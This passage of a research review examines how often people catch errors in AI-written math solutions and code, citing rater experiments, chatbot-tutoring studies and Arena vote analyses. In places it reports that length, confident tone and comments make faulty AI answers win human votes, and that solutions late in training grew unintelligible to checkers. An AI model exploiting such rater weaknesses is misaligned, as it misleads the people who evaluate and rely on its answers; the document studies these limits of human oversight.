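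The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have canceled out the benefits. Zhou and colleagues tested layouts that kept the content the same and mostly showed it one step at a time. The solutions that Kirchner and colleagues' contractors struggled with had also grown longer. None of these experiments varied length alone, but together they suggest that dividing a solution into clear steps helps only if it doesn't add much to read.

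### When the reader is still learning

Everyone in these experiments knew they were supposed to look for errors, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help usually wants to learn something or get an answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

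Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, so the detection rate may be higher than 15%, but the lower practice scores suggest that many believed the errors.

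Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for an expert but not for a beginner, who may not know enough to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

Prior knowledge also helped people spot errors in school-style math. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve problems and randomly assigned them to receive no feedback or AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those who had done better on a pre-test were better at recognizing faulty feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those who received none, but they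 learned more. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Feedback that was wrong half the time produced no significant learning gain.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the statistics study in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. They found that a less wordy chatbot made it easier for learners to detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed, perhaps because a warning on every reply doesn't help learners tell which replies are wrong.

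### What the time limit leaves open

The 45-second limit was the same for every version of the model, so Kirchner and colleagues could fairly conclude that hurried people judge some kinds of solution less accurately than others, but not that the same people would do equally badly with more time. Their instructions acknowledged that contractors might not manage to read everything. When a solution is too long to finish within the time limit, people make wrong judgments because they read too slowly. Given five minutes, a contractor might have judged the long solutions as accurately as the short ones, though with more effort.

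Even with more time, people probably could not have checked some of the long solutions, because many of those written late in training were unintelligible. To find out how much of the decline the time limit caused, researchers would have to show the same solutions to similar people with different time limits, which none of these studies did.

The students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had no time limit, but they still failed to identify at least a third of the faulty steps. They spent about 65 seconds on ordinary text, only 20 seconds more than the contractors were allowed. Removing the limit doesn't ensure a thorough check, because people decide when they have read enough. Visitors to Arena also vote without a time limit, and they receive no bonus for choosing correctly.

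Arena visitors compare two answers, while participants in these experiments checked single solutions. When the final answers to a math problem differ, visitors can tell that at least one is wrong, so the experiments' detection rates may underestimate how often visitors notice an error in those cases.

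## How well developers spot errors in short code

A disagreement between two programs is rarely as obvious as the one between €57 and €58, so a rater comparing code has to look for the error. Liu and colleagues used their 660 split pairs of short Python programs to measure how often developers find it.

### Three developers per pair

The tasks come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short exercises with enough tests to expose subtle bugs. Each of the 542 tasks supplied at most two pairs, and some easy ones supplied none because no model answered them incorrectly.

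Eighteen developers compared the programs. Two-thirds had a computer science degree, about 95% had more than two years' programming experience, and 43% rated their Python as advanced. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result. The developers also tried to pick the faster of two correct programs in 352 pairs and the more secure of two programs in 207 pairs.

| Developers judged | Published score | Right | Tied | Wrong | "Very high" confidence | Average time |
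|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 31.8% | 6.8 minutes |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 11.3% | about 9 minutes |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | about 9 minutes |

The published score gives half credit for a tie. Without that credit, the majority picked the correct program in about 76% of the 660 pairs. Some of those choices were probably lucky guesses. If developers who missed the error guessed right as often as wrong, lucky guesses account for about 6 of those 76 percentage points, and the detection rate is about 70%.

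A single developer would probably do worse than three together. If each were right 76% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of three would be right about 85% of the time. But developers sometimes make the same mistake. One task asked for a count of the lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". In another pair of programs, one failed only when the input was zero, and the developers couldn't tell the two apart.

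The developers were better at following a program's overall logic. When two programs searched for a palindrome in opposite directions, the developers consistently chose the right one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 reported nonexistent faults in it. The developers also outscored every model in the study on correctness. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 68.9%, but the models tested were from 2024.

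No developer reported low confidence in any of the three categories. For correctness, 68.2% of the answers were "high" and the rest "very high", yet the majority failed to pick the correct program in about a quarter of pairs. Developers were more often very confident about security than about efficiency, although they scored 15 points lower on security. The scale may be part of the problem, since it has only three levels and nothing between "low" and "high". A developer can also be sure that two programs are equally secure, which was the verdict on most security pairs.

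Across all three categories, developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, and the slowest 1% of judgments took more than 26 minutes. Three judgments cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. The undergraduates who checked arithmetic solutions without a time limit spent about a minute on each. Casual voters are unlikely to spend seven minutes on a few lines of Python, and evaluators working on harder problems under a time limit cannot, so the detection rate in most ordinary votes on code is probably below 70%.

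### Code without comments

The developers saw programs without comments, so no explanation of what the code was supposed to do could make a wrong program seem correct. Variable names, length and layout could still influence their judgments. They may choose differently when comparing full written answers that include explanations.

The pairs also mix correctness with authorship, because a person wrote every correct program and a model wrote every wrong one. A developer who noticed the difference in style could have used it to pick the correct program, or could have preferred the model's style and chosen wrongly. The study cannot separate these effects from real error detection. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that AI judges systematically underrated the correctness of human-written code and tended to overrate code by models. The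 developers' lead over the models may therefore come partly from how Liu and colleagues built the pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of comments only on two models they had trained to judge code, so their results don't show how comments affect people. When they put the comments back, one model's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and the other's from 59.5% to 53.3%. The comments may have made faulty code more convincing, but both models had been trained on code without comments, so the unfamiliar format could also explain the drop. A version of the second model trained with comments scored 60.5% on code with comments, slightly better than the original's 59.5% on code without them.

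In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers saw a series of correct functions from HumanEval, each with an AI-written assertion about its output, and had to decide whether the assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that matched the assertion exactly, claimed more than the assertion checked, left something out, or did both.

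The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but found no overall benefit. Programmers were significantly less accurate with an incomplete comment than with an exact one. They were right 54.3% of the time with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, a gap the researchers call anecdotal. Yet they felt surer of their answers with an incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). The accuracy finding is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for the number of comparisons.

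The commented version of `second_largest` has the opposite fault, because its first line overstates what the code does. Kaufman and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from such comments, though their participants judged one-line assertions, not whole programs.

Comments can also affect how programmers use correct code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem, then gave them an AI solution, with or without comments, to help them improve their own. Comments significantly influenced how much of the AI code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise. Every AI solution passed all its tests, so missed errors don't explain the effect.

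### Reading code and running it

To judge a program by reading it, a rater has to think of an input and work out what each line does with it. Running the program saves the rater from tracing each line, but the rater still has to choose the input. A rater who ran both versions of `second_largest` on [4, 9, 2] and [5] would get matching results and could reasonably conclude that the versions are equally good. Their results differ only when a list repeats its largest number. A careful reader might find the bug without running anything, by asking why only one version uses `set`.

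The developers in Liu and colleagues' study probably both read the code and tested it. They mention testing programs by hand in their notes, so their 84.9% does not measure reading alone.

Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' online survey read the code and accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who did better. The gap was largest for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect assertion fails when the first list contains a duplicate, the same sort of input that breaks `second_largest`.

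Programmers took 123 seconds on average to catch a bad assertion and 97 to wrongly accept one. The researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they worked, and the results suggest that the extra time goes into working through examples. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an input on which they thought it would fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. Programmers who see nothing suspicious may therefore never try the input that would have changed their minds. The ten programmers were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition.

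Running the code helps little if the rater tries only the obvious input. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 17 people, mostly students, chose among five AI-generated programs for finding the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string. If two pairs were equally common, the program had to return the one that came first alphabetically. None of the five programs was fully correct. Eight participants used an editor that showed the values of variables next to the code and updated them with every edit. The other nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements for anything they wanted to inspect.

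Three people in the group without the live display accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One never ran it. The other two each ran only one program on the supplied example, which contained a tie, but they saw only the final result and did not notice. One of these two had chosen the program partly for its comments, which began with the false claim that it resolved ties alphabetically. This is a single case, unlike Kaufman and colleagues' averages, but it shows how a false comment can satisfy someone who has also run the code.

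Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem by looking at the intermediate values, which showed two letter pairs with the same count. The groups were small, and the difference in how many people misjudged the programs could easily be due to chance. Still, the participants' mistakes suggest that being able to run code matters less than what raters run and how much of the result they can see. Ten of the 17 participants also said they had looked for short or readable code, so presentation influenced their choices even though their task was to find a working program.

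### Votes cast after running the code

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena on the premise that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. The site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses in the five months from February 2025. Visitors see the two models' results only after both programs have finished running, so a faster model gains no advantage. They can then click through the page or game, edit the code and vote. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, excluding conversations that had fewer than two exchanges or in which no code ran.

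That filter removed the votes that could have served as a comparison. The paper does not compare human votes made with and without running the code, so it does not show that running it improved anyone's judgment.

The study shows a benefit from seeing program output only for AI judges. The researchers gave 15 models the same conversations and asked them to predict the human vote, first from the code alone and then with screenshots or other output as well. Thirteen models did better with the output, including GPT-4o, which rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two did worse, including InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. These percentages measure agreement with voters who had seen the programs run, so a judge who sees the same output should agree with them more often, whether or not the voters were right.

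Two experienced programmers also rejudged 470 of the votes. They ran all the code, had up to ten minutes for each comparison and did not know how the voter had chosen. One agreed with 80.4% of the votes and the other with 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The programmers therefore agreed with the votes about as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that voters weren't clicking at random, but a voter and both programmers could all miss the same edge case, and the researchers had no tests to reveal it.

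Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is enough time to notice a blank page or a button that does nothing, but seldom enough to find out whether a booking form handles February 29 correctly. Web design made up 36.1% of the conversations, while problem solving, the category closest to `second_largest`, made up 22.8%. Running the code probably helps most with web design, where many failures are visible on the screen.

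Many of the models were hard to separate even after people had run the code. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reanalyzed the BigCodeArena votes and found that in 41% of the comparisons between models, the split was within 10 percentage points of even. Lee estimates that reliably detecting differences this small takes hundreds or thousands of votes, but the 45 possible pairings of the ten models average only about 105 votes each. A near-even split could mean that two models make equally many errors, or that voters miss the errors or care about other things.

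Running a program also gives raters more presentation to judge. In one conversation that Zhuo and colleagues describe, a visitor asked for an event planner and tried it out by entering a date, a time and a placeholder name. The form worked, but the visitor then asked for emojis, fun graphics and exciting colors because the page looked "very boring".

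## Experiments that separate errors from presentation

Most votes reflect both correctness and presentation. The best-known studies that separate the two mostly used general questions rather than math or code. How far their results apply to math and code depends on what kinds of errors the answers in those studies contained and how raters could have found them.

### Planted errors and short answers

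In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. A minor error might be an invented name. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The remaining versions had no factual errors but imitated a learner of English who makes spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind of answer was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

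The researchers recruited 377 Mechanical Turk workers with excellent records, who chose the better of two answers or called a tie. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Another 20 people, whom the researchers called experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs and spent about two minutes on each. All 20 had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was more in English than in the topics.

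Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a chess system that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on the 400-point scale described earlier.

| Version of the answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
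| About three major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowd workers rated a long answer 66 points lower when it had three major errors, and a correct answer 121 points lower when it was half as long. At those ratings, they would choose a long answer with three major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Experts rated answers 270 points lower for three major errors and 133 points lower for half the length, so they would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time. But three minor errors lowered the experts' ratings only about as much as halving the length did.

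The experts' ratings are less certain because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, compared with 880 of the crowd's. The crowd's ratings are bunched together, perhaps because many workers chose carelessly. But random clicking would shrink the effects of both length and errors, so it can't explain why length had a larger effect than errors. Workers glancing at the answers and picking the longer one could explain it.

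Wu and Aji left out math and coding questions because those answers take more effort and expertise to check. The errors they planted were mostly false facts or bad advice, which a reader has to recognize or look up, but a reader can find the mistake in the €57 answer by rereading the problem. A 100-word answer about stress probably contains more advice than a 50-word one, so preferring the longer answer is partly a preference for content. In the notebook problem, though, the two-line answer already contains everything the customer needs.

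### Errors in confident answers

*Style Over Substance* varied the errors and measured the votes, whereas a second experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* varied the tone and measured how many errors people reported. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language. The tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things, and none involved math or code. Crowd workers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

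| Tone of the answer | Crowd reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error the crowd reported was real, the workers flagged at most about 57% of the faulty cautious answers, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. The crowd reported the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. (These figures leave out refusals, which were much more common among the cautious answers.)

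The true rates are rough estimates, because dividing 300 answers among five tones leaves about 60 of each, of which perhaps a dozen were faulty. Still, the crowd workers also missed more misrepresentations of the request when the answer was assertive. Complexity had no comparable effect on the factual errors that workers reported.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. That could mean that people like assertiveness or that good answers tend to sound assertive.

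In the paper's first experiment, which used 900 answers, refusals lowered overall scores much more than factual errors did. Six of the ten error types affected the scores, and the other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, too rarely to judge their effect well. One group of workers marked the errors and another gave the scores, so factual errors may have had little effect because the people giving scores never noticed them.

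The four-step notebook answer also has a confident tone, with a line beginning "Check:" and a labeled final answer. A reader can test it with simple arithmetic instead of a web search. The study doesn't show whether a confident tone would also discourage people from doing the arithmetic.

### The weight of errors in real votes

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) included code and math in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate both answers on 29 properties, such as politeness, formatting and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then fitted a logistic model with a weight for each property, and reported each weight as the chance that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on all the others.

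For human voters, this chance averaged 62.9% for an answer with fewer severe errors, 52.5% for one with fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for one with fewer minor errors. Human voters therefore showed almost no preference for answers with fewer moderate or minor errors. When GPT-4-Turbo voted, the figures were 76.2%, 58.0% and 50.1%. But GPT-4-Turbo had also labeled the errors, so it was bound to look sensitive to them. The analysis doesn't count errors that a person might notice but GPT-4-Turbo would miss.

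The 62.9% could come from voters who noticed every severe error but cared only moderately, or from voters who noticed about a quarter of them, always voted against the answer when they did, and split evenly otherwise.

The results differed between the two categories closest to math and code, each with 400 conversations:

- In exam questions, human voters cared most about avoiding severe errors, followed by step-by-step solutions and an authoritative tone. This category mixes math with other subjects.
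- In code, they most favored novelty, rich information and length. Avoiding severe errors was not among the top three properties, although it came first when GPT-4-Turbo voted.

People may find a wrong exam answer easier to recognize than a bug, which could explain the difference. Labeling mistakes could also explain it. GPT-4-Turbo had to find bugs by reading the code, and if it missed some and reported others that weren't there, the estimated weight on errors would shrink even if voters had judged every program correctly. Four of the researchers checked a sample of answers from all categories and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors GPT-4-Turbo had listed, but they give no separate figure for code.

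In code, answers that admitted their limits were among the least favored. A programmer who asks for a `second_largest` function may prefer a faulty one with no warning to a correct one with a warning about untested inputs. However, the votes date from 2023, when models that admitted limits often had not done the task.

### Stated priorities and the pull of length

People say that they care about errors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them. "Factual and informative" averaged 88.7 out of 100, just below "helpful and relevant" at 89.6. The same people then scored answers from 21 models from 1 to 100. Their conversations with the models were about their values, a controversial topic or anything they liked, and the study has no separate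 results for math or code.

Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with the score. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, even after the researchers accounted for the model that wrote it and other features of the text. Lists and headings added 1.9 points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers took away 2.1. The survey had not asked about any of these features.

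People who prioritized a quality more highly didn't reliably favor the text feature used to measure it. For factuality, that feature was the density of numbers and capitalized words, which had almost no relation to how factual people thought an answer was, so the mismatch may come from a poor measure. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favor models that seemed strong on the qualities they valued.

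Those impressions may depend on length, because participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone could sincerely put facts first and still prefer longer answers because they take length as a sign that an answer is well informed. The dataset has no independent check of accuracy, so it can't show whether the longer answers were more accurate.

Participants' specific requests predicted their scores better than their general priorities did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. This suggests that asking raters "Would you rather have the two-line solution?" would predict their votes better than asking whether they value concise answers.

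Longer answers in PRISM may also have been better in other ways. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the length of explanations. Across three experiments with 179 people in total, they showed explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence, and asked how likely the AI's answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answer, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the PRISM scores.

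The questions were multiple-choice items from ten subjects and short trivia questions, and none called for a full solution or a program. The researchers expected most participants to be unable to answer the multiple-choice questions on their own. The results therefore apply best to raters who can't follow a proof or code and have only the explanation to go on. Participants' estimates became more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, for example by expressing doubt when that confidence was low.

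In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people who checked claims with an AI explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

### Comments and authorship of working code

Some experiments on code keep correctness constant by using only programs that work. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), 51 experienced programmers reviewed repairs to C programs. Some were told that the repairs came from "Bill", a programmer at a government contractor, and the others that they came from GenProg, software that patches a program by inserting, deleting and replacing lines until it passes its tests. Half of each group saw comments at the top of the code.

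Programmers rated Bill's repairs at 5.02 out of 7 for trustworthiness and GenProg's at 3.95. They would have used about 76% of Bill's and 41% of GenProg's. People actually wrote the repairs attributed to Bill, and GenProg generated the others. GenProg's patches often look odd to a programmer, so the difference in trust could come from the name, the code or both.

Alarcon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues that changed only who was named as the author. GenProg wrote all the repairs, but some programmers believed a person had written them. These programmers trusted that person less after reading the code, while those who knew the source trusted GenProg as much as before. The programmers seem to have judged the code against what they expected from its author.

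Comments made no significant difference in the 2020 study, but the evidence for that is weak. Each combination of author and comments had only about a dozen people. The researchers also dropped one of the five repairs from the analysis. Everyone who saw the human version of that repair without comments would have used it, compared with about 35% of those who saw it with comments. The researchers attributed the high approval rate to the small code change, but that does not explain why so many people rejected the commented version.

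Other work by the same group did find an effect. Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style*, changed only the comments in working code. According to the 2020 paper's summary, programmers then trusted the code less and were less willing to reuse it. The summary also describes an experiment in which programmers trusted working code less and spent less time on it when it was made harder to read. If raters react the same way to a terse but correct function, they may reject it before finding out it works.

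These results apply directly to matched pairs of working programs. They do not show whether good comments would make up for errors in a faulty program, because every program in the 2020 study worked.

### Missed errors, discounted errors and misplaced trust

The clearest evidence of missed errors comes from a second round of voting, in which Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. Because this question was only about accuracy, the workers must have missed the errors or not looked for them, rather than forgiven them for good style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* provides similar evidence, since workers whose job was to find errors reported few in assertive answers.

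Evidence that judges discount errors they notice is harder to find. Wu and Aji's experts ranked the versions for accuracy much as they had overall, which suggests that accuracy mattered a great deal to them. The clearest case of discounting involved GPT-4 as a judge, which sometimes identified factual errors in the longer answer in its written reasons and still preferred it to a short correct one. None of these studies documents a person doing the same. The weights that Li and colleagues estimated could include such cases but can't distinguish them from missed errors.

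Asking raters about errors may lead them to discount errors less, as well as notice more of them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, overall scores followed the errors more closely when they came from workers who had marked errors first than when they came from workers who gave only a score.

Wu and Aji's accuracy votes also show people treating presentation as evidence. The long and short correct answers were both free of factual errors, yet the crowd rated the long ones 93 points higher for accuracy and the experts rated them 140 points higher. With those gaps, the longer answer would win about 63% of the crowd's accuracy votes and 69% of the experts'. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments seem to have made the same inference, since they grew more confident as explanations got longer.

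People don't seem to reliably know which features of presentation go with correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers trusted the assertive ones more. Answers in complex language contained fewer errors than those in simple language, but crowdworkers made almost no use of this clue.

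## Which mathematical answers people choose

Votes on Arena show what people choose in ordinary use, whereas the experiments above controlled what raters saw. Jung and colleagues took their votes from a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025.

### About 490 split pairs

Arena's own tags marked 8,035 of the prompts as mathematics. GPT-5.2 judged that 2,773 of these, about a third, had a definite answer. The 2,143 on which the two AI graders agreed divide as follows:

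| Type of pair | Share | Approximate number | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 67% | 1,436 | 56% named a winner |
| Exactly one correct | 23% | 493 | 74% chose the correct answer |
| Both answers wrong | about 10% | 214 | not reported |

The 74% comes from 493 votes, so its standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/493), or about 2 percentage points, and its 95% interval is roughly 70% to 78%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats every vote as independent, but some visitors probably voted more than once and some questions recur. Across the whole release, visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry". Someone who asks a question like that usually knows the answer already and can easily spot a wrong reply, unlike a visitor who needs help with a tax calculation.

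Jung and colleagues also do not say whether the 74% is a share of all votes or only of those that named a winner. The wrong answer won 26% of the time if only votes that named a winner were counted, and less often if all votes were. For example, if 15 voters in 100 had declined to choose, the wrong answer would have won 11 votes and the correct one 74 of the remaining 85, or 87%.

Another of their figures is weak evidence for the first reading. They report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference. If every vote on a split pair had named a winner, a 74% success rate would produce a correlation of only about 0.48. A correlation of 0.71 would fit about 17% ties and 9% votes for the wrong answer. Correct answers would then have won 89% of the decisive votes, and the detection formula would give a detection rate of 78% instead of 48%, assuming presentation favors neither side.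 But the 0.71 may describe something else, such as how closely the models' accuracy tracks their win rates.

### How far to trust the graders

Jung and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash the question and both answers together, and the models gave a reason for each verdict. The researchers acknowledge that such graders make mistakes, so they used two. They compared the AI labels with labels from three people in another part of the study, on political questions, but report no such comparison for math.

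Grading errors could make the 74% figure too high or too low. Most pairs contain two correct answers, so even a low error rate would misclassify some of them as split. If both graders wrongly rejected 1% of the correct answers in those pairs, about 29 of the 493 split pairs would actually contain two correct answers. If voters divided evenly on those 29, they would have chosen the correct answer in about 76% of the true split pairs.

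Graders can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer, which makes voters look more accurate than they are. A confident derivation with a subtle flaw might persuade the voter and both graders. The graders would then record both answers as correct, and the voter's mistake would not be counted.

Leaving out the 630 disputed prompts could matter more. In the extreme case, if all 630 were split pairs and voters did no better than chance on them, the overall success rate would fall to about 61%. The real figure is probably closer to 74%, since many disputed pairs must be matched or have no clear answer.

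### The errors that got past voters

Some voters chose wrong answers to problems involving discounts, taxes and square roots. Jung and colleagues did not count how often voters chose correctly on such problems, so voters may be no worse at them than at others.

People may choose a wrong answer because they don't know which calculation the problem calls for. Suppose a price of €119 includes 19% sales tax, and a user asks how much of it is tax. The answer is €19, because the price before tax was €100. A model that takes 19% of €119 gets €22.61. Both amounts are plausible, and the wrong one looks more exact. To choose between them, the user has to work out which price the 19% applies to, which is probably what they wanted help with. A calculator would catch a multiplication error, but not the mistake of applying 19% to the wrong price.

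### Choosing between two correct answers

When both answers were correct, voters still named a winner 56% of the time, compared with 72.5% in the release as a whole. Some voters therefore seem to have called a tie because both answers were right.

Voters sometimes pick a winner without having a considered preference. The release also contains more than 1,000 prompts that are just greetings, such as "hi there". The replies barely differed in many of these cases, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Some choices between correct math answers may be just as arbitrary.

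Even so, these votes count as much as any others. Voters picked a winner in 56% of the 1,436 pairs with two correct answers, producing about 800 decisive votes, while the pairs with only one correct answer produced at most 493. Even if voters had picked a winner in every pair with two wrong answers, more than half of all decisive votes would have been between two correct answers.

To find out what voters might have been responding to, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for recurring traits in samples of 100 examples. It found six: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure, step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engagement with the user, such as follow-up questions. GPT-5.2 then compared the answers in each pair and decided whether one, both or neither had each trait.

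Of the winning answers, 50% were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had rich structure. With about 800 winners, the two-point gap between concise and elaborate answers could easily be chance. These votes therefore don't show the strong preference for longer answers that Wu and Aji found among crowd workers judging general questions. A two-line answer to the notebook problem has a fair chance against a longer one if both give €58.

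Length may still matter to individual voters. Someone checking homework may want only the number, while someone studying for an exam may want every step. If the two groups are about the same size, their preferences cancel out in the total. The paper also doesn't report how often losing answers had each trait, so its figures can't show whether any trait helps an answer win. If 50% of the losing answers were also concise, conciseness made no difference overall.

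Jung and colleagues also measured how similar the two answers were in style, by dividing the number of traits they shared by the number that at least one of them had. If one answer is concise and shows its derivation, and the other is elaborate, structured and also shows its derivation, they share one trait of four, a similarity of 0.25. When voters chose between two correct answers, the average similarity was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for answers paired at random. The researchers suggest that voters pick a winner when one answer stands out in style.

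The tagging method could produce the same gap by itself. GPT-5.2 labeled the two answers in a pair by comparing them, which makes it more likely to call one concise and the other elaborate. It did not compare answers from different pairs. A better test would compare pairs where voters chose a winner with pairs where they called a tie.

### The model that came first in math

The results for MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, suggest that presentation can matter a great deal. It ranked 19th overall but first in math, with 138 wins and 30 losses. It won 95% of its decisive votes on algebra questions and 92% on advanced number theory, yet it was only the fourth most accurate model in math by the graders' verdicts. Jung and colleagues link its success to a style that balances concise answers with clear structure and derivations.

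Accuracy alone probably can't explain MiniMax-M1's win rate of 82%. If it had been correct in every split pair and voters had treated it like any other correct answer, it would have won between 74% and about 89% of those votes, depending on how the researchers counted ties. If its pairs also had the same mix of split and matched pairs as the graded prompts, it would still have needed to win more than three-quarters of its matched pairs to reach 82%. A model with no advantage in presentation would win half of them.

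However, a model that gets harder questions will face more opponents that answer them wrong. The 168 votes also come from all of the model's math prompts, not just those with a definite answer. Its opponents may have been weaker than average, which a raw win rate does not correct for. One participant in the researchers' user study noticed that the model was bad at comparing decimal numbers but decided to overlook this, reasoning that students could probably do that themselves.

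### Which answers askers accept

People also choose between math answers on Math Stack Exchange, where volunteers answer questions and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied these choices as part of a project on what people value in creative and technical work. The volunteers' answers differ from AI answers in style and typical mistakes, but the asker similarly has to judge solutions to a problem they couldn't solve alone.

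The researchers tried to predict acceptance in two ways. They had an AI model write programs to score answers, and they had another model, Gemma 4, judge how well each answer met criteria written in plain English. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unaccepted one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

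The programs meant to check correctness scored at most .55, while the described criteria scored .65 to .66. The three strongest criteria were that every inference is justified, that the argument is brief, clear and feels inevitable, and that the steps are airtight with no hidden assumptions. Two of these concern correctness, so the difference in scores doesn't show that askers care more about style than about being right. Gemma 4 may be better than a short program at detecting gaps in a proof.

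The programs were weak checks. Spangher and colleagues reviewed all 940 program-based measures in their main results and found that only 17, all for code, could certify a property of a text, such as whether code passes its tests. Nearly all the rest were text statistics, such as length, structure and word counts. One program rated the plot of a short story by the story's length, paragraph breaks and number of words ending in "-ed" or "-ing". When the researchers built stricter checks for Math Stack Exchange, these predicted acceptance barely better than guessing, at .512.

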